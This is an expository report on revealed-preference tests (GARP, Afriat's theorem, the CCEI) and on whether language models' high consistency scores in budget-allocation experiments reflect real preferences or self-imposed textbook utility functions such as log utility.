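# Reasoning traces in budget-allocation tasks: do language models impose a textbook utility function, and is that a preference?

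## Budget-allocation tasks and how consistency is scored

In a budget-allocation task, a person divides a fixed budget between goods over several rounds, and the prices change from round to round. Economists use these tasks to check whether the person's choices are consistent, meaning that one unchanging ranking of outcomes could explain all of them. More recently, researchers have given the same tasks to language models.

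Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran a typical version of the task with GPT-3.5. In each of 25 rounds, the model divides 100 points between Asset A and Asset B. Only one asset pays out, and each has a 50 percent chance. The rates of return change every round. If a point in A returns 0.80 dollars and a point in B returns 0.20 dollars, a split of 90 and 10 pays either 72 dollars or 2. The researchers compute the consistency score using only the 25 splits and the rates.

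The prompt asks the model for the "solutions that you like most" and names no objective. This makes the task open, meaning that the model decides how to weigh a safe split against a lucrative gamble. A specified task would state the objective, such as the highest average payoff. An obvious approach for a model trained on a great deal of economics teaching is to write "assume log utility", a standard textbook formula, then solve for the maximum and report the result. If it does this in every round, its answers will fit together almost perfectly. The experiment may then have measured a preference of the model's, or it may have measured skill at a familiar exercise whose missing premise the model supplied itself. No published study appears to have counted how often models assume a utility function in this way in budget-allocation experiments, and the usual consistency score cannot detect it.

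### Budget lines and revealed preference

The price of a dollar in an account is the inverse of the account's exchange rate. If one point buys 0.80 dollars in account A, each dollar there costs 1.25 points. If p is the pair of prices and x is the bundle, meaning the pair of amounts the chooser holds in the two accounts, then the bundle costs p·x, which is the price of A times the amount in A plus the price of B times the amount in B. The bundles that cost exactly the full budget form a straight line, called the budget line, and changing the prices tilts or shifts it. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) had 93 students and staff at Berkeley choose points on such lines with a mouse, 50 times each, and paid them for one round drawn at random.

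A utility function assigns each bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles that rank higher. Experimenters can't observe this function, but they can observe choices and infer from them how the chosen bundle ranks against bundles the chooser passed over. Someone who chooses x when y cost no more reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y cost strictly less, the choice reveals that x is strictly better, assuming more money is always welcome, because the chooser could have bought y and something extra. Comparisons also chain together, so if x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x ranks above z.

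Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of comparisons leads from x to y, no choice may reveal y to be strictly better than x. Let xₜ be the bundle the chooser takes in round t at prices pₜ. Whenever a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ, GARP requires pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ, so xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ in the round where the chooser took xₛ.

### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that anyone who maximizes a fixed utility function, and always prefers more to less, will satisfy GARP. The surprising part is the converse, which goes back to Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*. For any finite set of choices, three statements stand or fall together:

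- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each round, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of rounds s and t.
- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function U such that every xₜ maximizes U(x) among the bundles with pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ.

In the second statement, uₜ is a utility level that the analyst assigns to the bundle from round t, and λₜ is the value of one extra unit of budget in that round. Once the analyst has found such numbers, they can define a suitable utility function U(x) as the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all rounds t. The graph of this function is made of flat pieces, at most one per round, with slopes proportional to that round's prices. The analyst does not have to assume a formula behind the choices, a point central to Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982).

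This patchwork function is an as-if utility, meaning that it fits the choices whether or not anything in the chooser corresponds to it. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the theorem in these terms in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, writing that a consistent dataset "can be thought of as" the work of a utility maximizer. Andrews (2026) also points out in *Revealed Rationality* that many different utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

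A utility function can fit a subject's choices without showing how the subject made them. With a few exceptions, one of the Berkeley subjects spent nearly the same amount on each account whatever the prices, which is exactly what log utility implies. The subject may really have had the attitude to risk that log utility describes, or may just have halved the money every time. Both explanations predict the same choices on the same budget lines, so Afriat's theorem applies equally to both.

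The same gap between fit and mechanism appears in biology. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies GARP to the worm's feeding choices and distinguishes "technical" rationality, which is consistency of choice, from "psychological" rationality, which is logically consistent reasoning. Evidence of technical rationality neither presupposes nor establishes psychological rationality.

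### A violation and its score

Suppose a chooser has a budget of 100 to spend on two goods in each of two rounds. In round 1 the prices are (1, 2) and the chooser buys (20, 40), which costs 20 + 80 = 100. In round 2 the prices are (2, 1) and the chooser buys (40, 20), which also costs 100. In both rounds the chooser buys more of the more expensive good.

At round 1's prices, (40, 20) would have cost 40 + 40 = 80. The chooser could have bought it with 20 left over but chose (20, 40) instead, so (20, 40) is strictly better. In round 2, the chooser took (40, 20) when (20, 40) would also have cost 80, so (40, 20) is strictly better. No ranking allows both, so the choices violate GARP.

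The inequalities in Afriat's theorem also have no solution for these two rounds. The inequality for round 1 is u₂ − u₁ ≤ −20λ₁, and the one for round 2 is u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

A set of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it, and most people violate it at least once in a long series, so experimenters usually report how far the choices are from satisfying it. The standard measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which ignores comparisons between bundles that cost nearly the same. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost no more than the fraction e of what the chooser spent (pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ). Strict preference uses the same e with a strict inequality. A lower e discards more comparisons and leaves fewer chances for a contradiction. The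 CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds.

In the example, both rejected bundles cost 80 out of a budget of 100. At e = 0.90 the effective budget is 90, so both comparisons still count and the contradiction remains. When e falls to 0.80, neither bundle costs less than the reduced budget, so the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.80.

Choices can violate GARP and still receive a CCEI of 1. Suppose a chooser picks (50, 50) at prices (1, 1) and (0, 100) at prices (0.5, 1). At the first prices the two bundles cost the same, so the first choice reveals (50, 50) to be at least as good. At the second prices (50, 50) would have cost only 75, so the second choice reveals (0, 100) to be strictly better. Together the choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 breaks the tie and removes the violation, so the formula returns a CCEI of 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero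 if an experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions, and choosers spend their whole budget and respond only to the current round. Ties can occur when prices and answers are round numbers.

### Whether a random chooser would pass

A high consistency score means little if almost anyone would get one. In the extreme case, the budget lines never cross and no pair of choices can violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) illustrates this with two parallel lines. An experiment needs power, meaning a good chance of detecting choices that no single ranking produced.

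The usual check comes from Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. The researcher simulates choosers who pick a point uniformly at random on each budget line, then counts how many of them fail. Choi and colleagues did this with 25,000 simulated choosers for each of three lengths of their Berkeley experiment:

| Rounds | Random choosers with no violation | CCEI above 0.95 | CCEI above 0.90 |
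|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

With ten rounds, half of the random choosers score above 0.90. With fifty, they average 0.60, and only 12 of the 25,000 score above 0.90. Results also differ between designs with the same number of rounds. Chen and colleagues used 25 rounds, and 99.9 percent of their simulated choosers violated GARP, whereas the Berkeley simulation implies 95.7 percent for 25 rounds. The gap presumably comes from the price draws and from how each team treated near-ties. Whatever the cause, a power figure applies only to the design it was calculated for.

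Random choosers are also a rather weak benchmark. Andreoni and colleagues object that the budget lines may cross in a region where random points often fall but real choosers rarely go. The simulation then makes the test look powerful even though the experiment has little chance of detecting an inconsistent person. They instead build synthetic choosers by drawing each allocation from those that real subjects made on the same line. This would work poorly for a language model that gives nearly identical answers in every run. If the answers were fully identical, the synthetic choosers would match the originals and pass or fail exactly as they did.

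A powerful test can thus rule out luck, but it is much less able to rule out a simple decision rule. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), 1,182 Dutch adults made 25 choices between the same kind of two accounts and averaged a score of 0.881. The researchers point out that somebody who put every point into the first account in every round would score a perfect 1. Those choices satisfy GARP because they maximize the utility function U(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Yet this rule is a terrible way to choose between two equally likely accounts, since in many rounds it means buying only the more expensive one.

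Choi and colleagues propose a stricter score for this case. When the accounts are equally likely, swapping their labels should make no difference, so the analyst adds a mirror image of every choice to the data and recomputes the CCEI. A person who always backs the first account now also appears to back the second, which makes their choices inconsistent. On the combined data the Dutch average drops from 0.881 to 0.733. The test penalizes indefensible rules like this one, but not sensible ones such as splitting the points equally, because the mirror image of an equal split is the same split. Choi and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be consistent because they have adopted a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem, in which case the preference ordering their choices reveal need not be their true one. The same concern accounts for much of the difficulty with language models.

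### What a score below 1 means

Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues persuasively that a CCEI of 0.80 does not mean that a person wasted 20 percent of the budget or was 80 percent rational. Waste implies some goal that the chooser could have reached for less money. That goal cannot be utility, because a violation of GARP means that no single utility function fits the choices.

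The waste reading also fails if waste means what the chooser would have saved by buying each bundle at the other round's prices. Echenique gives a pair of choices with a CCEI of 0.80 in which this swap saves 35 percent. The worked example above has the same CCEI, and there the swap saves exactly 20 percent (80 + 80 instead of 200), but only because the numbers are symmetrical.

The index is also unreliable for comparing choosers. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two ways of spending a budget, either a tenth on the first good and the rest on the second, or the reverse. Alice uses the first way in nine rounds out of ten, while Bob switches every round. Most people would call Alice more consistent, but at the prices in this example of Echenique's, both score 0.80. In other examples from the same note, the chooser with the less stable preferences scores higher. The index depends on the worst contradiction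 in the data and little on how often contradictions occur, so a single odd round can lower the score of an otherwise consistent chooser.

Varian suggested the popular cutoff of 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", by analogy with the thresholds of statistical significance, and it has no deeper basis. When one language model scores 0.998 and a group of people scores 0.980, the model's higher score means that a smaller adjustment would remove every violation on those budgets, but the index does not by itself establish that the model is more rational.

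### Reasoning traces

All of these scores use only prices and allocations. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to give just the number of points for each asset, so there was no written reasoning to examine. Newer models often do produce written reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. The trace can include trial calculations and second thoughts.

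A trace differs from an explanation that the experimenter requests along with the answer. In the second case the prompt asks for an allocation and a justification, and the model composes both as its reply. If the justification comes after the numbers, it cannot have influenced them. A trace comes first, and because a language model generates each new word from all the text before it, the numbers can depend on what the trace contains. (Some prompts ask for the reasons first and the numbers second. The order is then the same as with a trace, but the text is still a justification written on request.)

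The reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer, but the order doesn't prove that it did. A model that writes "assume log utility" in its trace, differentiates, and arrives at 50 points for each account may have got the 50 from the derivation. It may equally have been going to split the points evenly anyway, and produced a derivation that gives that result.

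## Textbook utility functions and other routes to the same allocation

In this report, a solver imposes a utility function when it names a form, such as log utility, sets the parameters, such as the weight on each account, and finds the allocation that maximizes utility within the budget. Writing "assume log utility" completes only the first of these three steps.

Varner (2026), in *Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios*, openly uses four utility functions from consumer theory to allocate money among stocks. Each stock gets a preference weight computed from its expected growth and its sensitivity to the market. An optimizer then finds the share counts, subject to limits on risk and trading. Varner compares the functions as tools rather than as descriptions of anyone's tastes, and finds that the choice of stocks affected final wealth more than the choice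 of function.

In the task with two equally likely accounts, the second step, choosing the weights, is almost automatic because the stated odds suggest equal ones. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 divide points between money now and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. The food task, however, doesn't indicate what meat is worth relative to tomatoes, so a solver would have to make up the weights as well as the form of the utility function.

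### Four routes to an allocation

A model can arrive at an allocation by imposing a utility function or by following a decision rule, such as "split the points equally" or "put everything where the rate is higher". Such a rule maps the rates directly to an allocation without ranking outcomes.

A model can also weigh reasons in words and then name a number without using a formula. For example, it might reason that account A pays better but that ending up with almost nothing would be bad, and so choose a split of 60 and 40. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) examines written rationales for risky choices and finds that models calculated expected values far more often in civilian scenarios than in military ones. OpenAI's o3 still calculated at a high rate in the military scenarios, while GPT-4o rarely did in any context. The options had equal expected values by design, so the calculation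 could not have settled the choice.

Finally, a model can answer at once. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) demand "ONLY an integer". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) goes further and restricts the choice to a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. The analysis then treats the scores the model assigns to the possible tokens as a utility index. That index is the analyst's description, since the model has written no utility function down. (A reasoning model told to output only an integer may still write a long trace first. The instruction restricts the answer, not necessarily what precedes it.)

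*ZEBRA* (2026), a system for dividing a spending budget among the phases of a coding job, implements three of these routes. In one version a language model gives the allocation in one shot, and in another it may reason first. In the main version, a model call produces a utility curve for each phase, of the form quality = a(1 − e^(−b·budget)), and a separate solver, which is ordinary software, finds the best division. The engineers chose the form of the curve, the model helped set the parameters, and the solver did the maximizing, whereas a reasoning model that imposes a utility function in a budget-allocation task does all three itself.

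Decision rules and utility functions are sometimes hard to tell apart. "A pays twice as much, so everything goes to A" is a decision rule, while "to maximize the expected payoff, put everything in A" imposes a very simple utility function. A workable test is whether the trace mentions a quantity to be maximized. Anyone counting routes in traces would have to set a convention like this beforehand, because both sentences lead to the same allocation.

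### One family of utility functions

The textbook functions a model is most likely to use belong to one family. Suppose each point in account A returns r_A dollars and each point in account B returns r_B dollars. The chooser puts s_A points in A and s_B in B, with s_A + s_B = 100, and receives r_A s_A or r_B s_B dollars with equal probability.

The family assigns a payoff of x dollars the utility u(x) = x^ρ/ρ, or u(x) = ln x when ρ = 0. The parameter ρ, called the curvature, is at most 1. At ρ = 1 every extra dollar adds the same utility. Below 1 each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and the effect gets stronger as ρ falls. The chooser maximizes the average utility of the two payoffs:

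½ u(r_A s_A) + ½ u(r_B s_B)

At the best split, moving a little money from one account to the other should make no difference. A small addition to A raises average utility at the rate ½ r_A^ρ s_A^(ρ−1), and the same expression with B in place of A holds for the other account. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

s_A / s_B = (r_A / r_B)^(ρ/(1−ρ))

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general solution for bets on prediction markets, where the two outcomes need not be equally likely. With equal chances, that solution reduces to this one. At ρ = 1 the exponent is undefined, and the best choice is to put everything in the account with the higher rate.

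Take rates of 1 and 0.5, so that a point in A returns twice as much as a point in B. The family then recommends quite different things:

| Utility function | ρ | Points in A / B | Payoff if A pays / if B pays | Decision rule with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 1 | 100 / 0 | $100 / $0 | Put everything in the better account |
| Square root | ½ | 67 / 33 | $67 / $17 | Split in proportion to the rates |
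| Log (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 50 / 50 | $50 / $25 | Split equally |
| Leontief | −∞ | 33 / 67 | $33 / $33 | Make the two payoffs equal |

Textbooks usually write two of these functions in another form. With equal weights, Cobb-Douglas utility is the square root of the product of the two payoffs. Its logarithm is the average of ln x_A and ln x_B, and taking a logarithm doesn't change which bundle ranks highest, so Cobb-Douglas and log utility pick the same split. Leontief utility, which the family approaches as ρ falls without limit, is the smaller of the two payoffs. A chooser who maximizes it will always make the two payoffs equal.

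The functions also give different allocations when the rates change. When account A's rate is 0.80 and the other account's is 0.20, the square-root chooser puts 80 points in A, the Leontief chooser puts in 20, and the log chooser stays at 50.

Human subjects rarely stick so closely to one row of the table. In the Berkeley experiment, Choi and colleagues found one subject who nearly always equalized the payoffs, as Leontief utility implies. When the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, no subject always put everything in the cheaper one, as maximizing the expected payoff would require. Three subjects secured at least ten tokens in each account and spent the rest on the cheaper one, a rule that is not in the table.

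### Rules and functions that cannot be told apart

In the log row the exponent is zero, so the rates drop out of the solution and the split is 50 and 50 in every round. The choices of the Berkeley subject who spent equally on both accounts therefore fit both log utility and simple halving. If a model returns 25 answers of 50 and 50, we cannot tell from the choices which procedure it used.

Square-root utility (ρ = ½) has the same problem. Its exponent is 1, so it gives the same allocation as the rule "split in proportion to the rates." This match matters because the curvature that Chen and colleagues fit to GPT-3.5's risky choices is close to ½. More generally, splitting the points in proportion to the rates raised to any power k above −1 gives the same allocation as the utility function with ρ = k/(1 + k). For example, splitting in proportion to the squared rates matches ρ = ⅔.

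*Identifying Rule-Based Rationality* (Halevy and Mayraz, 2024) gives good reason to doubt that the utility function is the real explanation of people's choices and the rule only a shortcut to it. Consistent choosers behave as if they maximized a utility function, but maximizing is itself a rule, so they also behave as if they followed a rule. To test which description fits people better, Halevy and Mayraz had 324 subjects divide budgets among two, three or six "companies", one of which would win at random. Subjects first tried both allocating case by case and designing an investment rule for a whole set of problems. They then chose one of these methods for ten further problems, and two-thirds chose the rule. Most of the rules that subjects designed had no simple utility function behind them.

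Some rules have no equivalent utility function. One of Halevy and Mayraz's examples is to buy equal numbers of shares in every company priced at no more than twice the cheapest. With a budget of 450 and prices of 6, 12 and 14, the rule buys 25 shares in each of the first two companies. At prices of 8, 9 and 16, it buys about 13.6 shares in each of the three. Each purchase would have cost less than 450 at the other set of prices, so each is revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The violation is small, with a CCEI of about 0.97.

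With only two accounts, the same threshold rule does maximize a utility function, namely ⅔ of the smaller payoff plus ⅓ of the larger one. Under that function, equal payoffs are best until one account costs more than twice as much as the other, after which it is best to put everything into the cheaper one. One Berkeley subject behaved much like this, choosing safe splits at moderate price ratios and putting everything into one account at extreme ones. Choi and colleagues describe the subject as switching between behaviors that are each consistent with expected utility but not with each other. A single function outside the expected-utility family can still fit both, so even visible switching between two rules doesn't rule out a utility function.

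These matches depend on the task. If account A paid with probability ⅔, Yang and colleagues' solution for log utility would put 67 points there whatever the rates, whereas an equal splitter would still put in 50. The difference is larger in the risk task in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, where the model divides 100 dollars between cash and a gamble that is equally likely to double the stake or lose it. The gamble adds risk without raising the average payoff, so an agent maximizing log, square-root or Leontief utility would put nothing into it, while an equal splitter would put in 50.

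When a model gives only a number, different routes can also lead to similar answers. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which a prize starts at $2 and doubles with each toss until a coin lands heads. The expected payoff is infinite, but 26 models named a finite price at the higher of two randomness settings, with a median of $10. These prices are consistent with ordinary caution, but Huang and colleagues note that they might only reflect a learned sense of what number is reasonable.

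They then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes it worth less to anyone who prefers more money to less. Bids from 26 of the 28 models tracked the limited game's expected value of 21 dollars. Many models therefore bid more for the worse game, which no utility function that increases with money can explain. The most likely explanation is that the models switched to bidding the expected value once it was finite.

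### Why the solver has to choose

A maximization problem needs an objective and a constraint. Chen and colleagues' task is open, so its prompt supplies only the constraint.

The task rules out some splits for anyone who cares only about the chances and amounts of money. At rates of 1 and 0.5, putting fewer than 33 points in A gives the larger payoff to the account with the lower rate. Because both accounts are equally likely, swapping the two payoffs would leave the gamble unchanged and use fewer points, so such a split is a mistake. Every split with 33 to 100 points in A remains open, because each is the best one for some value of ρ.

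Economists have debated a similar question about the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that amounts to maximizing log utility. Some of its supporters have recommended it to investors in general. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts economist Paul Samuelson's objection that no single strategy can maximize every utility function. Samuelson accepted the mathematics. An investor with log utility should follow the Kelly criterion, but investors need not have log utility. Similarly, when a model writes "assume log utility" over a budget of 100 points, its allocation may follow from that assumption, but the budget doesn't require the assumption.

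A model could instead point out that the objective is missing, but that seems unlikely if models behave here as they do elsewhere. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) finds that models struggle to notice missing information in a prompt and usually answer anyway. Optimizing the wording of an incomplete prompt didn't make up for the missing facts, because they had to come from the user. A budget-allocation task is different in that asking what the model likes most arguably leaves the decision to the model. Either way, a model must supply an objective before it can calculate an allocation.

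### Possible grounds for the choice

No published experiment appears to have tested why a model would fill in log utility rather than another function in budget-allocation tasks. The following explanations are therefore hypotheses, supported at best by evidence from similar tasks.

The simplest alternative explanation is that models choose log utility because it is easy to solve. With equal odds, it gives a 50/50 split with little calculation, and maximizing expected payoff only requires comparing two rates. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-ME*, tested 27 models on microeconomics exercises and found that models sometimes solved a simpler problem than the one they were given. But expected payoff is about as easy to maximize as log utility, so a tendency to pick log utility over it would need another explanation.

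Familiarity could be that explanation. Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility in 1738 to resolve the St. Petersburg puzzle, and Cobb-Douglas is a staple of introductory consumer theory, so both will have appeared many times in a model's training data. Training on mathematics may also strengthen the tendency to use a formula. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models and conversational models choose differently under risk, and its comparison of paired open models suggests that fine-tuning for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two types. It is less clear what that training favors. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that think before answering default to maximizing expected gains without explicit instructions, which points to the expected-payoff row instead.

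A model could arrive at a 50-50 allocation by following a familiar rule for dividing things or by applying a familiar utility function. Chen and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in writing about dividing things, and that GPT-3.5 may fall back on them when the prices appear in an unfamiliar format.

A model may also be giving the answer it predicts the asker wants. Points, exchange rates and random payment resemble an economics experiment, and an economist might favor an answer based on economic theory. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 requests for financial advice written by ordinary people, and its advice relied on simple heuristics and round numbers. With an "academic" prompt that mentioned life cycle planning, the economic theory of spreading consumption over a lifetime,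 the model relied less on heuristics and smoothed spending better. That prompt also gave fuller details of each person's finances and told the model to act in the user's best interest, so the change can't be attributed to the academic wording alone. The researchers could also fit a standard economic model to the advice, and the fitted model implied unusual patience, even though much of the advice came from rules of thumb.

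The remaining possibility is that the model picks a utility function because of some view about which outcomes are worth having. It might favor log utility because it prefers a moderate gamble to either a certain payoff or an all-or-nothing bet. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives some reason to take this seriously, since single-token choices implied attitudes to risk that differed enough between models to change how they would rank portfolios. Those attitudes appear before the model writes any derivation, so they could in principle influence which function it names. The paper leaves open whether they persist when a model deliberates at length.

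A model may choose a function for more than one of these reasons, and some of them overlap. A function that is easy to solve is also likely to appear in textbooks, and a model that expects an economist to read its answer has a reason to use a familiar one. The reasons still differ in how the choice should respond to changes in the task. A choice based on ease should change when another function becomes easier to solve, and one based on a guess about who is asking should change with the wording of the request, while one based on a settled view about outcomes should stay the same in both cases.

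## How a self-imposed utility function changes consistency scores

A model's consistency score depends on whether it uses the same utility function in every round and maximizes it correctly, not on why it picked that function.

### One function in every round

Suppose a model adopts a utility function U under which more money in both accounts is always better, and finds the true maximum of U in each of 25 rounds. Its choices then satisfy GARP, whatever the formula for U. To see why, take any two rounds t and s, in which the model chose the bundles xₜ and xₛ:

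- If xₛ was affordable in round t, the model could have taken it. It took the maximum instead, so U(xₜ) ≥ U(xₛ).
- If xₛ would have left some budget over in round t, the model could have bought xₛ plus a little more in both accounts. That larger bundle beats xₛ and was still affordable, so U(xₜ) > U(xₛ).
- A chain of such comparisons from xₜ to xₛ passes the inequality along, so again U(xₜ) ≥ U(xₛ).

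Suppose every choice maximizes the same increasing utility function U. In a GARP violation, the chain from xₜ to xₛ would imply U(xₜ) ≥ U(xₛ), while the choice that contradicts it would imply U(xₛ) > U(xₜ). These inequalities can't both hold, so there is no violation and the CCEI is 1.

The argument doesn't depend on the formula for U. Expected payoff, log utility and equal payoffs all produce a perfect score. So does a function that counts a dollar in account A as worth ten dollars in account B, which would be hard to defend when the accounts are equally likely. In the task with meat and tomatoes, a model can arbitrarily give meat 70 percent of the weight and still score 1, as long as it uses the same weight every time.

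Log utility is especially safe, because its constant 50-50 split leaves no calculation to get wrong.

### Switching functions between rounds

The guarantee disappears if the model solves different functions in different rounds, even if it solves each one perfectly.

Suppose each point returns 1 dollar in account A and 0.50 dollars in account B in round 1. The model writes that it will maximize the expected payoff and puts all 100 points in A. It receives 100 dollars if A pays out and nothing if B does. In round 2, each point returns 1.25 dollars in A and 1/3 of a dollar in B. This time the model chooses to make the two payoffs equal, as Leontief utility requires. It puts about 21 points in A and 79 in B, and receives about 26.3 dollars whichever account pays out.

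At round 1's prices, a dollar costs 1 point in A and 2 points in B, so (26.3, 26.3) would have cost 79 of the 100 points. The model chose (100, 0) instead, which reveals (100, 0) to be strictly better. At round 2's prices of 0.8 and 3, (100, 0) would have cost 80 points, so choosing (26.3, 26.3) reveals that bundle to be strictly better. The two choices together violate GARP, although each trace looks sound on its own. The contradiction disappears only when the budget shrinks below 80 percent of its original size, which removes the second comparison, so the CCEI is 0.80.

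Other switches do more or less damage:

| Round 1 (rates) | Round 2 (rates) | Payoffs in round 1 / round 2 | Cost of the other round's bundle in round 1 / round 2 | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff (1, 0.50) | Equal payoffs (1.25, 1/3) | (100, 0) / (26.3, 26.3) | 79 / 80 | 0.80 |
| Expected payoff (0.80, 0.60) | Log (1, 0.15) | (80, 0) / (50, 7.5) | 75 / 80 | 0.80 |
| Square root (0.80, 0.20) | Log (1, 0.13) | (64, 4) / (50, 6.5) | 95 / 94.8 | 0.95 |

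The second row probably shows the more realistic danger, because expected payoff and log utility are the two easiest functions to solve. In the third row, the functions are similar and the score only falls to 0.95, the usual cutoff for calling a chooser consistent. A model could therefore switch between similar functions without anyone noticing from the score.

Changing the weights between rounds has the same effect as changing the function. Suppose a model uses Cobb-Douglas utility for meat and tomatoes, with a weight on meat of 50 percent in the first round and 70 percent in the second. If the rates for meat and tomatoes are 1 and 0.5 in the first round and 0.8 and 0.7 in the second, its CCEI is 0.98, slightly below 1, the score for perfectly consistent choices.

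Not every switch leads to a contradiction. If both rates rise in round 2, for example, the model can afford more of everything, so its two choices can't contradict each other. But in a 25-round experiment each round forms a pair with 24 others, and the CCEI depends on the worst contradiction, so a single round solved with an unusual function can lower the score through any of those pairs.

Whether a model switches functions between rounds may depend on how the experimenter runs them. Chen and colleagues asked all 25 questions in one continuous conversation, so earlier answers remained in context. A reasoning model could then reuse a function it named in an earlier round, if the conversation includes its earlier traces. If the conversation retains only the allocations, the model has to infer its earlier function from them or choose one again.

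### Arithmetic slips

A model that sticks to one utility function can still violate GARP if it misapplies it. For example, a model using square-root utility should split its points in proportion to the rates. At rates of 0.80 and 0.40, it correctly puts 67 points in A and 33 in B. At rates of 1 and 0.32, it should put 76 in A and 24 in B, but it swaps the two numbers. Together, these choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.95.

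If the model reversed the numbers in every round, though, its score would be 1. Reversing the square-root solution always makes the two payoffs equal, so the model would be maximizing Leontief utility by accident. The score therefore detects errors only when they are irregular.

Models sometimes fail to carry out an objective they are given. *PyGAAMAS*, a software project from the French computer science laboratory LIRIS, told models to maximize two players' total income and offered four ways to divide money. The right answer was 400 dollars for one player and 300 for the other. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 chose it only half the time, but it always chose correctly when it wrote a short program to make the decision. The project attributes such errors to either bad arithmetic, such as treating 500 + 100 as more than 400 + 300, or misreading the objective. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, justified one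 of its choices by appealing to fairness, although it had been told to maximize the total.

Newer models make fewer mathematical errors, and the math for splitting a budget between two accounts is not hard. If a current reasoning model scores low, a change of utility function between rounds seems a more likely cause than a mathematical error.

### What GPT-3.5 did in 2023

The best-known scores come from GPT-3.5, which wrote no derivation. Chen and colleagues prompted it to act as a human decision maker and gave it the 25-round task in four domains, repeating each one 100 times. For comparison, they recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned them to the standard task or one of two variations.

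| Domain | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, reversed price wording | GPT-3.5, 11 discrete options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain had no GARP violations. The violations that did occur were small on average. In the risk domain, the mean score was 0.998, so the five runs with violations must have averaged about 0.96. Making the model's output more random made no real difference to the scores, and neither did telling the model to act as a child, an elderly person or a college graduate.

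To test whether GPT-3.5 was ignoring prices, Chen and colleagues measured how the relative amounts it bought moved with relative prices. A correlation of −1 means that it always bought relatively less of whatever became more expensive. GPT-3.5's correlations ran from −0.951 to −0.992, and people's from −0.673 to −0.826. But a chooser can pass this check without reading the prices. Someone who puts 50 points in each account every time would get exactly −1, because 50 points buy fewer dollars in the more expensive account.

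The scores fell sharply in the two variations. In one, the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" rather than "1 point = X units." The budget lines were the same, but 88 percent of GPT-3.5's runs in the domain with a stranger scored below 0.9. In the other, the model had to pick one of 11 points on the budget line. People's scores also fell, though by less. The second variation also changed the question from "What is your allocation?" to "Which is the best?", wording that may suggest there is a correct answer.

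Chen and colleagues speculate that GPT-3.5 fell back on the familiar "50-50 split" when the price wording was reversed. They also speculate that it tended to pick the first or last option from the list because "all or nothing" is a common phrase in that setting.

The 50-50 conjecture can't fully explain the score of 0.698, because a model that always split the points equally would be maximizing log utility and would score 1. Its price correlation would also be −1, whereas the measured correlations under the reversed wording were −0.053 for risk and +0.267 for the task with a stranger. If GPT-3.5 had instead always split the points in proportion to the reversed numbers, putting more points where a dollar costs more, the payoffs would be equal every time and it would again score 1. To get a low score, the model must have mixed habits from round to round or made errors that followed no rule.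 This is in effect the function-switching problem, although GPT-3.5 was probably not using utility functions.

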